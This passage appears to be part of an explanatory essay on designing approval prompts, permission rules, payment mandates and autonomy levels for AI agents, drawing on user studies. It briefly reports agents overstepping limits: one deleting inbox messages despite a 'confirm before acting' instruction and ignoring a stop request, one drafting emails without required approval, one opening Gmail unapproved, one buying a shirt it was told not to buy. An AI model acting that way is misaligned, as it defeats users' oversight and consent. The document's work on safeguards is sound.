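The UK experiment is the best evidence for letting the agent act first, but its algorithm had advantages that many agents lack, including a clear goal. The researchers defined the best portfolio from each investor's choice of lottery. A passenger who says "get me there before ten for at most $200 extra" gives an agent a similarly clear goal. If she asks for "a nice hotel near the office," the goal is less clear, and seeing three options may help her work out what she wants.

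Investors could also overrule the algorithm before its choice had any effect, because the researchers didn't draw the returns until the end of the week. They could choose again the week after. Many agent actions leave no time to object. For example, Claude Code now acts without waiting for approval by default, so a file may be gone before the user sees the command that deleted it. If an action can't be undone, an agent can give the user time to object by delaying it, such as by holding an email for ten minutes before sending it.

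The quality of the agent's choices matters even more when it acts first, because users tend to leave bad choices in place as well as good ones. Suppose 40 of 100 passengers on a cancelled flight don't see the agent's message in time. If the agent picks a suitable flight 95% of the time, acting first gives 38 of the 40 a suitable flight and 2 a poor one, while waiting leaves all 40 without a seat. If it is right only half the time, 20 of them end up with a poor flight, and waiting might have been better if the tickets are non-refundable.

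The investors also knew in advance that the algorithm would invest for them unless they stepped in. An agent needs the same permission, and a passenger who doesn't answer a message hasn't given it.

When the passenger has given that permission, the agent can combine the two designs. It could book a 6 a.m. seat that she can cancel for free within 24 hours, tell her at once, and list two alternatives. The designer still has to decide what the agent does if she hasn't replied when the 24 hours are nearly over. Keeping the ticket is better if she is asleep and needs to travel, but cancelling is better if she has already found a train. The agent can't tell which is true from her silence, so when she hands over the task, it should ask whether to keep or cancel the ticket if she doesn't reply.

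## Choosing which actions need approval

Rebooking a flight can take an agent dozens of actions, and few passengers would want to approve them all, so designers need a way to decide which ones need confirmation. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, offered a method based on expected utility. It scores each option's possible outcomes, weights the scores by likelihood, and chooses the option with the highest total.

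Horvitz used the method in LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated how likely she was to want an appointment made from it. LookOut then did nothing, asked whether she wanted one, or opened her calendar and filled in the details. Suppose making the appointment scores 1 if she wants it and 0 if she doesn't, doing nothing scores 0.2 if she wants it and 1 if she doesn't, and asking scores 0.8 either way. With these invented scores, LookOut should do nothing if the probability that she wants the appointment is below 25%, ask if it is between 25% and 80%, and make the appointment if it is above 80%.

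The thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying when the user is concentrating on something else, so LookOut should require more certainty before opening one. When the user is in a hurry, failing to help is worse, so LookOut can act on less certainty. Users could also set the scores or the thresholds themselves.

Several of the 12 design principles Horvitz listed also apply to approvals. A system should consider how much a question would disrupt the user before asking it, choose a moment when she is ready, make wrong guesses easy to fix, and do less when it is unsure. For example, when LookOut couldn't determine which day an email referred to, it showed the whole week instead of guessing.

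### A rule for a single action

Once a passenger has asked for a new flight, doing nothing is rarely useful, so the agent mainly has to choose between acting and asking first. The choice depends on five quantities:

- p, the probability that the action is what she wants
- L, the loss if it isn't
- d, the catch rate, or the share of wrong actions she rejects when asked
- c, the interruption cost
- v, the value she puts on making the decision herself

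If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. Asking reduces this to (1 − d)(1 − p)L, because she catches some of the wrong actions. It also costs her c and gives her v. Asking is therefore better when

(1 − d)(1 − p)L + c − v < (1 − p)L

which simplifies to

d(1 − p)L + v > c

Suppose the agent is 97% likely to have picked the right ticket, a wrong one would cost the passenger $50, a prompt takes $0.25 worth of her time, and she puts no value on deciding for herself. If she is attentive and catches 90% of wrong tickets, asking is worth 0.9 × 0.03 × $50 = $1.35, so the agent should ask. If she catches only 13.6%, as the testers did with Anthropic's planted commands, asking is worth about $0.20, less than the $0.25 of her time it would take.

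But the ticket is just as risky for the inattentive passenger. If the agent asks her before buying it, her expected loss only falls from $1.50 to about $1.30, so she needs another safeguard, such as a way to undo the purchase, a delay before it goes through, or an automated check.

Even when the rule favours asking, a prompt may leave much of the risk in place. If a wrong ticket cost $5,000, a prompt would be worth $20.40 to the inattentive passenger, far more than the $0.25 it costs, but almost $130 of the $150 expected loss would remain. A designer can use the rule to decide whether a prompt is better than no prompt, but still has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

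The value a user places on making a decision can also change whether the agent should ask. If the inattentive passenger valued the choice at $0.10, asking about the $50 risk would be worth about $0.30, so the agent should ask. She would get to make a decision she wanted to make, but she would catch no more wrong tickets.

The rule applies only to actions the user has left to the agent's judgement, and never overrides her instruction to ask first.

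The formula also assumes that she approves every good action. If she wrongly refuses 5% of good tickets and each refusal costs her $10, perhaps because the fare rises while the agent searches again, the value of asking falls by 0.05 × 0.97 × $10, or about $0.49.

The interruption cost also varies between prompts. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) adds an extra penalty for questions that are demanding or that the agent could have avoided, rather than weighting all questions equally. An unnecessary prompt may also make the user less attentive to the next one, so counting only the few seconds it takes can understate the interruption cost. Estimating p, v and c for a particular person is a separate problem.

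A request for a missing fact needs a slightly different calculation, because the answer can lead the agent to a better action as well as stop a bad one. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares the expected improvement from an answer with the effort of giving it. This method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in four domains, including flight booking. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that a question has no informational value if the answer would not change the agent's beliefs, its authorisation or the value of its later actions. For example, an agent that can't choose seats and would book the same flight either way shouldn't ask whether the passenger prefers a window or an aisle seat.

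### When a prompt is not enough

Being able to undo a wrong action reduces the loss it causes. If the passenger can cancel the ticket for free within 24 hours and would notice four out of five wrong tickets in time, the average loss from a wrong ticket falls from $50 to $10, and the expected loss per purchase falls to $0.30. A prompt would then be worth $0.27 to the attentive passenger, barely more than it costs, and about $0.04 to the inattentive one.

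*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* tested this approach with a filesystem that keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's files until the user accepts them. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as with the usual set-up and interrupted users less. But once an agent has read a password, that can't be undone, so the filesystem prompts the user before an agent opens sensitive files. The final review also works only if the user pays attention.

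A delay has a similar weakness, because it helps only a user who looks again before the action goes through. But an automated check could examine the action during the delay.

Automated checks work better with information about what an action does. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested an automated approver for coding agents with and without a report of each command's observed effects. With the report, it blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of dangerous tasks and the corresponding command in 1.0% of similar but safe tasks. Without the report, it blocked the command in 61.8% of the safe tasks.

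Such a check can also make prompts more useful. Suppose a check with the same accuracy examines 1,000 purchases, of which 30 are wrong. It would flag about 25 of the wrong ones and 10 of the correct ones. If the agent asked only about those 35, roughly 72% of its prompts would concern a wrong purchase, and each prompt would be worth about $4.90 even to the passenger who catches 13.6% of wrong purchases. She might also catch more, because she would see far fewer prompts and most would matter. About five wrong purchases would still go through without a prompt.

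A few actions are too risky for an agent to take, even if it asks first. Anthropic designed auto mode never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command herself, which takes more thought than clicking "yes".

### Where to ask in a long task

In a long task, an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks, such as booking a trip and editing an image. For most tasks, participants saw the result only at the end, which seven of the eight disliked.

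When something went wrong, participants usually checked whether the result was right, went through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake, corrected it, and waited while the agent redid the work from there. More frequent checks shorten the search and the wait, but users have to confirm more results.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose an agent takes ten steps of 10 seconds each and gets one wrong, with the error equally likely at any step. The user takes 10 seconds for each confirmation and 3 seconds to inspect a step during diagnosis. She confirms again after the agent redoes its work. The table leaves out the time needed to explain the correction because it is the same in every case.

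| When the user checks | Confirming | Diagnosing | Redoing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 110 s | 3 s | 10 s | 123 s |
| After every two steps | 60 s | 4.5 s | 15 s | 79.5 s |
| After every five steps | 30 s | 9 s | 30 s | 69 s |
| Only at the end | 20 s | 16.5 s | 55 s | 91.5 s |

If the agent makes no mistake, checking only at the end takes 10 seconds, and checking twice, after every five steps, takes 20. With these figures, checking only at the end is quicker on average if the chance of a mistake in the whole task is below about 31%.

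In Zhou and colleagues' model, each step can have its own probability of success and its own times. The model assumes that after a step goes wrong, every later state is wrong until someone fixes it. If the user has verified everything up to step i, the chance that the first error comes at step m is the chance that all the steps in between are right, multiplied by the chance that step m is wrong. If each step is 90% reliable, the chance that the first error comes at the third step after step i is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 8.1%.

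The model then considers each place j where the next check could go. The expected remaining time, T(i, j), is:

T(i, j) = time to confirm step j
+ P(no error by j) × B(j)
+ the sum, over each possible first error m, of P(first error at m) × [time to diagnose, correct and redo + B(m − 1)]

Here B(j) is the shortest expected time to finish once the user has verified step j. After an error at step m, she knows the steps up to m − 1 are right, so the calculation continues from there. The algorithm starts at the last step, which is always checked, and works backwards to find the best next check from every earlier point. If a correction changes the agent's plan, the algorithm runs again on the remaining steps.

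The model places checks closer together where the agent is less reliable. In a five-step example, the first two steps succeed 70% of the time and the others 85% or 90%. A user who has verified step 1 should check again after steps 2 and 3, then only at the end. In a simulated 16-step task, the model's schedule had checks after almost every step when each was no more than 70% reliable, and only at the end when each was 99% reliable. As agents improve, therefore, saving users time becomes a weaker reason to interrupt them.

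Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice with an error at the same point, once with the model's schedule and once with a check only at the end. The schedule cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred it. The schedule saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when the error came in the middle, but added 4.5% when the error came late.

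The comparison used tasks that contained an error, so it overstates the time saved with an agent that often makes no errors. It also doesn't show that users need such a detailed model. In simulations, the schedule was only slightly faster than the best schedule that placed checks at random with a fixed probability. Much of the benefit may come from choosing a sensible number of checks.

The model also treats a step as correct once the user has approved it. In the earlier study of eight people, participants missed an error in 5 of 40 trials. If users miss an error at a check, they may wrongly trust every step before it, and the next diagnosis will start too late in the sequence to find the cause.

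A bigger limitation is that the model includes only time. It might schedule the passenger's check after the agent has bought a non-refundable ticket, because redoing the purchase takes only seconds. A designer can use the ask-or-act rule to require a prompt before the payment, then use the schedule to place any other checks. Zhou and colleagues likewise suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

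### Approving a plan or approving steps

A user who approves a plan approves many actions at once, but may not notice if the plan is bad. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 people, split into four groups, six everyday tasks in a simulation. One group accepted whatever the agent did, one could correct individual steps, one could edit the plan, and one could do both.

| Share of tasks done correctly | No involvement | Correct steps | Edit the plan | Both |
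|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Exchange currencies | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Set and change alarms | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

The overall differences were not statistically significant, but the individual tasks show which errors each kind of review can fix. The currency exchange plan combined two transactions into one step, so the agent carried out only one of them. People could fix this only by editing the plan, though most didn't. The trip plan was correct, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, so correcting steps helped and editing the plan did not. The alarm plan was also correct, and people who edited it often made it worse.

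Participants tended to trust any plan that looked sensible. In the three tasks that began with a correct plan, 75% to 97% of each group judged correctly whether to trust it, compared with 3% to 27% in the three that began with a flawed plan. One participant wrote that "the plans look nice" and saw no room for improvement. Reviewing plans or steps also took more mental effort and left people less confident.

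These results may understate how useful plan approval can be. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, a weak model by current standards, and some of the flaws concerned the format the agent needed rather than what the user wanted. Participants were also carrying out someone else's instructions, whereas people booking their own travel can judge a plan by their own preferences, such as whether they are willing to get up at four for a 6 a.m. flight.

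Plan approval suits choices that depend on the user's goals, such as whether to fly or take the train, while step approval suits details the agent learns only as it works, such as the final price. Including limits in the plan can reduce the number of later prompts. If the user approves "buy a seat on the 6 a.m. flight for up to $140 extra", the agent can buy a seat for $120 extra without asking again, but it needs to ask if the seat is $200 extra.

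### What a prompt should show

Even an attentive user can't catch a mistake that the approval prompt doesn't show. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice data into a file called report.csv, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so a normal prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

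The researchers tested four kinds of prompt with 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Every volunteer judged six unsafe and six legitimate requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
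| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the consequence, in this case that the file contained the full invoice data, may have helped further and saved some reading time. Stating it didn't help with violations that depended on several earlier steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the consequence. Half of the requests were unsafe, so people may have been more suspicious than they would be at work.

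The ask-or-act rule can be used to estimate roughly when the fullest prompt is worth the extra effort. That prompt raised the catch rate to about 76%, from 45% with the short description. For the ticket with a 3% chance of a $50 loss, the increase would prevent about $0.46 in expected losses. The extra 17 seconds would cost about $0.09 if the user's time is worth $20 an hour. But people also refused almost 6 percentage points more of the legitimate requests. If the same rates applied to tickets, the fullest prompt would be worthwhile only if wrongly refusing a good ticket cost less than about $6.50.

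A prompt should also tell the user whether she can undo the action and what will happen after she answers. The study didn't test either, but both affect her decision. She can approve a refundable ticket quickly and correct a mistake later, but she should check a non-refundable one more carefully. Refusing is easier, and the agent is less likely to misread the refusal, if the prompt explains what the agent will do instead.

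The prompt "Allow payment to the airline?" leaves out the extra cost, the arrival time, the ticket's restrictions, and what the agent will do if the user says no or doesn't reply. A better prompt might read: "Buy a ticket on the 6 a.m. flight for $140 more than your old fare? The flight arrives before your meeting. You can't cancel or change the ticket. If you say no, I'll look for trains and won't buy anything without asking. If you don't reply by 9 p.m., I'll let the seat go."

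The price and cancellation terms should come from the airline's booking page rather than the agent's memory, and the passenger should be able to open that page from the prompt. Otherwise she may approve a convincing summary that is wrong. Her approval should cover only the ticket she saw. If the fare or terms change before the agent pays, it has to ask her again, unless she has already approved a limit that covers the change.

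## Letting users set rules in advance

A $140 limit on a fare change saves the passenger one prompt on one trip. A standing rule can save her prompts on every trip, but only if it settles the decision in advance, as "allow" and "never" do. An "ask" rule leaves the decision open, so how well it protects her depends on the prompts that follow.

Stating a rule in a chat doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan cites a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to. A rule is dependable only if software outside the model can block actions that break it.

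### Describing actions by their consequences

An agent acts by calling tools, which are operations that outside services provide, such as sending an email or changing a booking. There may be hundreds of tools with technical names, so few people could write a sensible rule for each. Yan instead lets people write rules about four consequences they would recognise: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

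To connect such rules to real tools, Yan built a program that sits between the agent and the services it uses. It works as follows:

1. When the agent connects to a service, a language model reads each tool's name, its description and the inputs it accepts.
2. The model labels what the tool can do, how sensitive its data is, and whether it affects other people, money or the physical world.
3. When the agent calls a tool, the program applies the strictest rule that matches the labels. If the user allows sending but has chosen "never" for private information, a tool that emails bank statements won't run.
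4. If no rule matches, or the model was unsure of its labels, the program asks the user.

Yan tested the model on 100 unfamiliar tools, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Its labels matched the human labels for a tool's main action 90% of the time, but for the full set of actions only 69% of the time. In a simulation of "never" rules, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Asking the user about uncertain cases cut the misses to 11% and raised unnecessary interventions to 7%. The remaining misses were tools that the model had labelled wrongly but with high confidence.

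Someone who chooses "never delete" probably expects the rule to work every time, so missing one tool in nine is a serious failure. Yan accepts that the program isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. The program also labels what a tool can do in general, without checking the details of each call. An airline's "change booking" tool might move a passenger to an aisle seat at no charge or to a $900 business-class seat, and the program would treat the two calls alike.

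Even with perfect labels, one rule may not suit everything in a category. *Contextual Agent Security* (Bagdasaryan, 2025) points out that whether an agent should delete an email depends on its content, the user's goal and whether the account is for work. *PAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues) similarly contrasts a general permission to transfer money with permission to transfer $100 to Bob. Narrower rules fit each case better, but the user needs more of them.

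### What users can set, edit and revoke

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that apply different permissions for different users. Six let users write rules in everyday language, and five offered fixed choices such as "always", "once" and "never", with one system offering both. Another five didn't let users write rules and instead predicted them from the task. The rest relied on security labels, structured rules or program code, which would be hard for most people to use.

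*AC4A* (2026) describes a system that turns requests in everyday language into enforceable rules. A user can ask it to let an agent see her calendar for July, and a language model converts the request into a formal permission that she can check and edit before it takes effect. But permissions can overlap. If she grants access to October and later to the whole year, the agent can still see October after she deletes the October permission, because the full-year permission covers it. A better interface would show her what the agent can still see after she deletes a permission.

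Only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents between late May and early June 2026 and found that they generally did better on this but had other problems.

| Agent | What the user could set | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | Sometimes created an email draft without asking under "Needs approval" |
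| Claude Cowork, a desktop agent | Approval for access to a folder or for deleting files in it | No way in the app to revoke a permission from the session that had it |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Approval for each action that needed permission | No way to approve actions in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | No permission settings for its remote browser | Could open Gmail there without the approval that chat mode required |
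| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Approval for each action, or an optional automatic reviewer | The reviewer applied to every tool in the session |

The unapproved email draft did little harm by itself, since the user could delete it. The lapse matters because the user had chosen "Needs approval" and could reasonably expect to be asked first. The only stricter setting was "Blocked", which would stop the agent from drafting emails at all. Michael and Roesner reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic.

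Some of these settings may have changed, particularly since Anthropic announced in October that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps. Coding agents offered finer control. According to documentation Yan consulted in August, Claude Code users could set rules for particular commands, folders and websites as well as whole tools, and Codex combined fixed policies with a sandbox. A programmer can use such rules to protect one folder, but someone who wants an agent to email only her family may have no equivalent setting.

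### Testing rules against prompts

The 34 people described earlier, who had to approve or refuse every action in a simulated day, were one of three groups in Yan's experiment with 113 US adults from outside the software industry. The day's tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

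For the second group, a model had reviewed the actions beforehand. It allowed eight and referred ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. Before the day began, the third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of the four consequences. Five required actions, such as looking up the journey time to the airport, had none of these consequences and ran automatically for this group.

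| | Approve every action | Automatic review | Users' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Share of overreach prompts approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment for the action and the order of events, users' own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than automatic review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The assistant completed most required actions in all three groups.

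Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four consequences. Of the 245 attempts at overreach in this group, the rules blocked 31, allowed 15 and sent 199 to the user, who approved 133 of them.

The rules did not reliably save time over the single day, but they might over a longer period. Participants spent about 98 seconds answering prompts, which leaves roughly 31 seconds for writing the rules. If they kept the same rules and answered at the same speed on a second, similar day, they would need only the 98 seconds, compared with 142 for people who had to approve everything.

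### Why users' own rules blocked less

Careless "allow" rules explain little of the result. Even if the group had blocked all 15 actions these rules let through, it would have stopped only about 46% of overreach. Prompt fatigue is also an unlikely explanation, because people who had to answer 18 prompts approved a smaller share of overreach than those who averaged 10.9. Fatigue could still become a problem over weeks of use.

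The rules may also have changed which people saw each prompt. Someone who strongly objected to an action could have blocked it with "never", leaving more willing people to answer the prompts. To test this, the last column of the table below counts everyone who didn't see a prompt as refusing it.

| Overreach | Approved by those who approved every action | Approved under users' own rules, among those prompted | The same approvals as a share of all 35 people |
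|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% | 89% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% | 54% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 59% | 49% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% | 43% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 48% | 43% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 61% | 54% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% | 49% |

Even on that assumption, approval was at least as high as in the first group for all seven actions. So the willingness of those who saw the prompts can't explain the whole difference.

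The groups might also have contained different kinds of people. Yan first assigned participants at random, then recruited more only for the group that wrote rules. Among the people recruited before that change, the gap was larger, at 25.0 percentage points, although only 16 of them had written rules. The later recruitment therefore probably didn't cause the result, but chance differences between such small groups may have affected its size.

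The breadth of the categories helps explain why people chose "ask". Before the task, participants answered questions about two examples in each category. When their two answers differed, they usually chose "ask" for the whole category, as someone might if they wanted an agent to delete duplicates but not old records. "Never" rules in mixed categories blocked 11 required actions.

But broad categories can't be the whole explanation. Both attempts to access private information were overreach, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for that category and only 10 chose "never". Participants couldn't have known that "never" would block only overreach. If all 35 had chosen it, the group would have blocked about 54% of overreach, close to the 60% blocked by people who had to approve each action.

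None of this explains why people approved more often once prompted. Someone who has written "ask me first" may see a prompt as a sign that the rule is working and feel safer approving the action. The instructions may also have contributed, because Yan told the automatic-review group that the assistant would ask when it was unsure, which gave people a reason to be suspicious of a prompt. Under users' own rules, a prompt meant only that the action fell into a category such as spending.

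Yan didn't ask participants why they approved particular actions, so these explanations are guesses. A follow-up could ask everyone to approve the same actions but randomly vary the reason given for asking, such as "You asked to approve all spending" or "You didn't ask for this purchase". If the second wording produced more refusals, designers could improve protection by changing the wording of prompts, without changing the rules.

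Approving overreach isn't always a mistake, but there is no sign that the rules matched participants' wishes better. Their decisions agreed with their earlier answers no more often than under automatic review. In 56 cases, a participant who had answered "Never" to a similar example before the task then wrote an "ask" rule, and in 24 of these they approved the action.

Participants also felt about equally in control under all three designs, so a designer couldn't have discovered the weaker protection from their ratings. Yan suggests showing people, as they choose a rule, some of the actions that would trigger a prompt and how often prompts might appear. A passenger who saw that "ask" would lead to a prompt about an unrequested lounge pass might choose "never" for extras and keep "ask" for fares. The experiment involved one scripted day and no real money, so it can't show whether people would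 learn to write better rules from experience.

### Turning one decision into a rule

A user could create rules from the decisions she makes while the agent works, instead of writing them before she knows what it will do. But it is hard to tell how far each decision extends. If she approves a $120 flight change, she might also allow any change up to $120 on this trip, any change with the same airline, or any travel purchase. Her approval fits all of these rules, so it doesn't show which she would accept.

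*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for testing different ways of involving users in permission decisions. It compares six permission assistants in three scenarios, using three kinds of simulated user. According to Yan's account, one assistant turns a single decision into a broader rule, and the simulations showed that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one.

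An agent can create too broad a rule from a single approval. In an example from Brigham and colleagues, someone emails a user and asks her agent to forward the details of a family reunion. Only the user may know whether the sender is a relative or a stranger. If she approves and the agent turns this into "share reunion details with anyone who asks", a stranger could get them next time. A rule naming her cousin's email address would be safer, but the agent would have to ask her more often.

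Brigham and colleagues found that user input could greatly improve privacy and security, and that AI help could make deciding less work. No assistant was best in every situation. Because the users were simulated, the comparison can show what a rule does once someone has accepted it. Real people may read a suggested rule less carefully than the simulation assumes.

Yan suggests that the agent propose a narrow rule after several similar approvals and let the user confirm it. After a user approves three messages to her roommate, for example, the agent could offer to stop asking about messages to him but keep asking about new recipients. That way, the agent doesn't treat her approvals as consent to a rule she has never seen. Some systems go further and predict permissions, as *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes.

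Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users say whether a refusal applies to one action or to an entire approach. A passenger who refuses a $200 fare could choose between "not this ticket" and "nothing over $140 on this trip". If the passenger can't specify this, the agent might return with a $195 fare or stop looking for flights.

### Payment mandates

Most of the rules so far depend on software close to the agent, but for payments, the seller and the companies handling the money can check them too. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives an example of why this could help. A user asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The shop sees a valid digital pass that the user approved weeks earlier but never sees the instruction not to buy.

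Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, is now developing it further. The protocol uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a checkout mandate, which covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate, which covers how it may pay.

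If the user is present, she sees the final order and approves it, much as she would approve any online purchase. If she won't be there, she approves limits in advance. Suppose a passenger wants a seat on the 6 a.m. flight if the price falls below $140. The purchase would then work like this:

1. The agent repeats back what it thinks she wants, and she confirms that it may buy the ticket in her absence.
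2. She approves the limits on a screen that no language model controls, for example with a fingerprint. This creates "open" mandates, which don't yet refer to a particular order.
3. When the agent finds a ticket, the airline signs the details of the order. The agent then signs "closed" mandates for that order and sends them with the open ones.
4. The airline checks the order against her limits on what to buy. The company that supplies the card details checks the payment against her limits on spending.
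5. If a check fails, that company rejects the mandate and the agent can't use it to complete the purchase.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* allows spending limits to include a price range, a list of permitted sellers, a particular card, and a total budget for repeated purchases. The protocol recommends that mandates expire as soon as the task allows. An agent can't present an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected, which is meant to stop it from buying two tickets with permission for one.

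These checks use ordinary program code rather than a language model's judgement. An agent that misread "under $140" as "under $400" after the passenger signed would fail the check. But if it made the same mistake before she signed, and she approved $400 without noticing, it would pass every later check. The confirmation screen needs the same care as any other prompt, especially because one approval may cover purchases she won't see until later.

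A mandate can also be correct but incomplete. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) notes that someone who asks for a holiday under $3,000 has approved a budget, not every choice the agent makes within it. A $140 limit doesn't stop the agent from buying a ticket for a flight that lands after the passenger's meeting. AP2 lets developers define new kinds of limit, but each needs a precise way to check it. "Arrives before ten" is easy to check if the order includes the arrival time, but "close to the main stage" needs a definition of close.

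AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* allows a seller that is unsure it can meet the user's needs to have her return to confirm the purchase or supply more information. This could prevent a bad purchase, but she could also miss the ticket if she is asleep. The agent should therefore tell her before she signs that the seller may still need an answer.

Mandates can also provide evidence in a dispute by connecting what the user approved with what the agent bought. They don't establish who should pay for a mistake, and AP2 leaves the process for settling disputes to others. In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, which would generally require agents authorised to act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. The bill also describes these agents' authority as limited and revocable. Fortune points out that it wouldn't expressly require records that connect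 the user's instruction to the purchase across all the companies involved.

For now, the protection depends on which companies take part. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shopping standard that works with AP2, uses these mandates only if both the business and the agent's platform support them. EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, is developing its own way to show companies what a consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). If the passenger's airline supports neither, her $140 limit exists only in the agent's software, and she may prefer to approve the final payment herself.

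## Setting the autonomy level for one user

A passenger's rules cover only the situations she thought of beforehand. For everything else, her agent needs an autonomy level for each kind of task, and the right level differs from person to person. A designer could find it like this:

1. Divide the agent's work by what can go wrong, for example into choosing seats, buying refundable tickets, buying non-refundable tickets and writing to strangers. Give each kind of task its own level.
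2. Start each kind at the level that similar users choose for it. Where they disagree, start at the stricter of the common choices.
3. Ask the user two or three questions about the kinds on which similar users disagree most.
4. Record what she approves, refuses, changes and undoes, and give more weight to behaviour that shows she was paying attention.
5. Widen slowly. When the evidence supports more freedom for one kind of task, propose a single step and wait for her to accept it.
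6. Narrow fast. If she complains or undoes what the agent did, go back to asking about that kind of task at once, and tell her.
7. Show her all the levels on one page, with the reason for each, and let her change any of them with one tap.

The steps favour caution because a level that is too strict is easier to fix than one that is too loose. The passenger can turn off prompts she doesn't want, but she may not find out that the agent has too much freedom until it has bought a non-refundable ticket. A cautious start also fits what people told Fell (2026) in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, a study based on interviews with 12 people about having an AI agent manage their household energy. All of them wanted the agent to begin by giving advice and acting only with explicit permission, though some could imagine allowing more once it had earned their trust.

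### Predicting a new user's answers

Wu and colleagues tested how well software can predict what someone will let an agent share. They asked just over 200 US adults to train an imaginary assistant. In one scenario, the assistant was fetching last year's tax details and a tax program requested the user's Social Security number. People could answer "Yes, always share", "Yes, but ask me next time", "No, but ask me next time" or "No, never share".

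For entertainment and for smart homes, about 85% of people either allowed every request or refused every one. Only 32% to 44% were that consistent for travel, shopping and finance. In travel, people chose "always share" for 43.9% of requests involving their calendar but only 17.8% of those involving their cloud storage, which held documents such as passport scans. A single autonomy level would therefore be too coarse for all travel requests.

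The predictor combined a language model, which read a person's earlier decisions, with a method that found other people who had made similar decisions. It was right 85.1% of the time. Guessing "always share" for every decision would have been right 69.3% of the time, so the predictor made about half as many errors.

Accuracy was only 66.9% without any of the user's earlier decisions and rose to 77.7% with her decisions on one to four scenarios, which is good evidence for asking a few questions at the start. Questions that divide people are likely to be more useful. In the study, people split almost evenly on whether to share account credentials, while nearly everyone gave the same answer about their music listening history, so the agent would learn very little by asking about music.

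In every 100 decisions, the predictor would still wrongly withhold data about ten times and wrongly share it about five times. If an agent wrongly withholds a passport number, the booking stalls until the passenger supplies it, but nobody can take back a number shared with the wrong company.

Accuracy also varied by user and by type of data. It averaged 97.6% for the fifth of users who were easiest to predict and 69.7% for the fifth who were hardest. For one person, who shared freely in some domains and refused in others, the predictions were right 49% of the time. For payment details, accuracy was 59.1%, mostly because the predictor withheld details that people would have shared. When Wu and colleagues kept only the most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but these covered just 26% of requests, so an agent would still have to ask about the other 74%.

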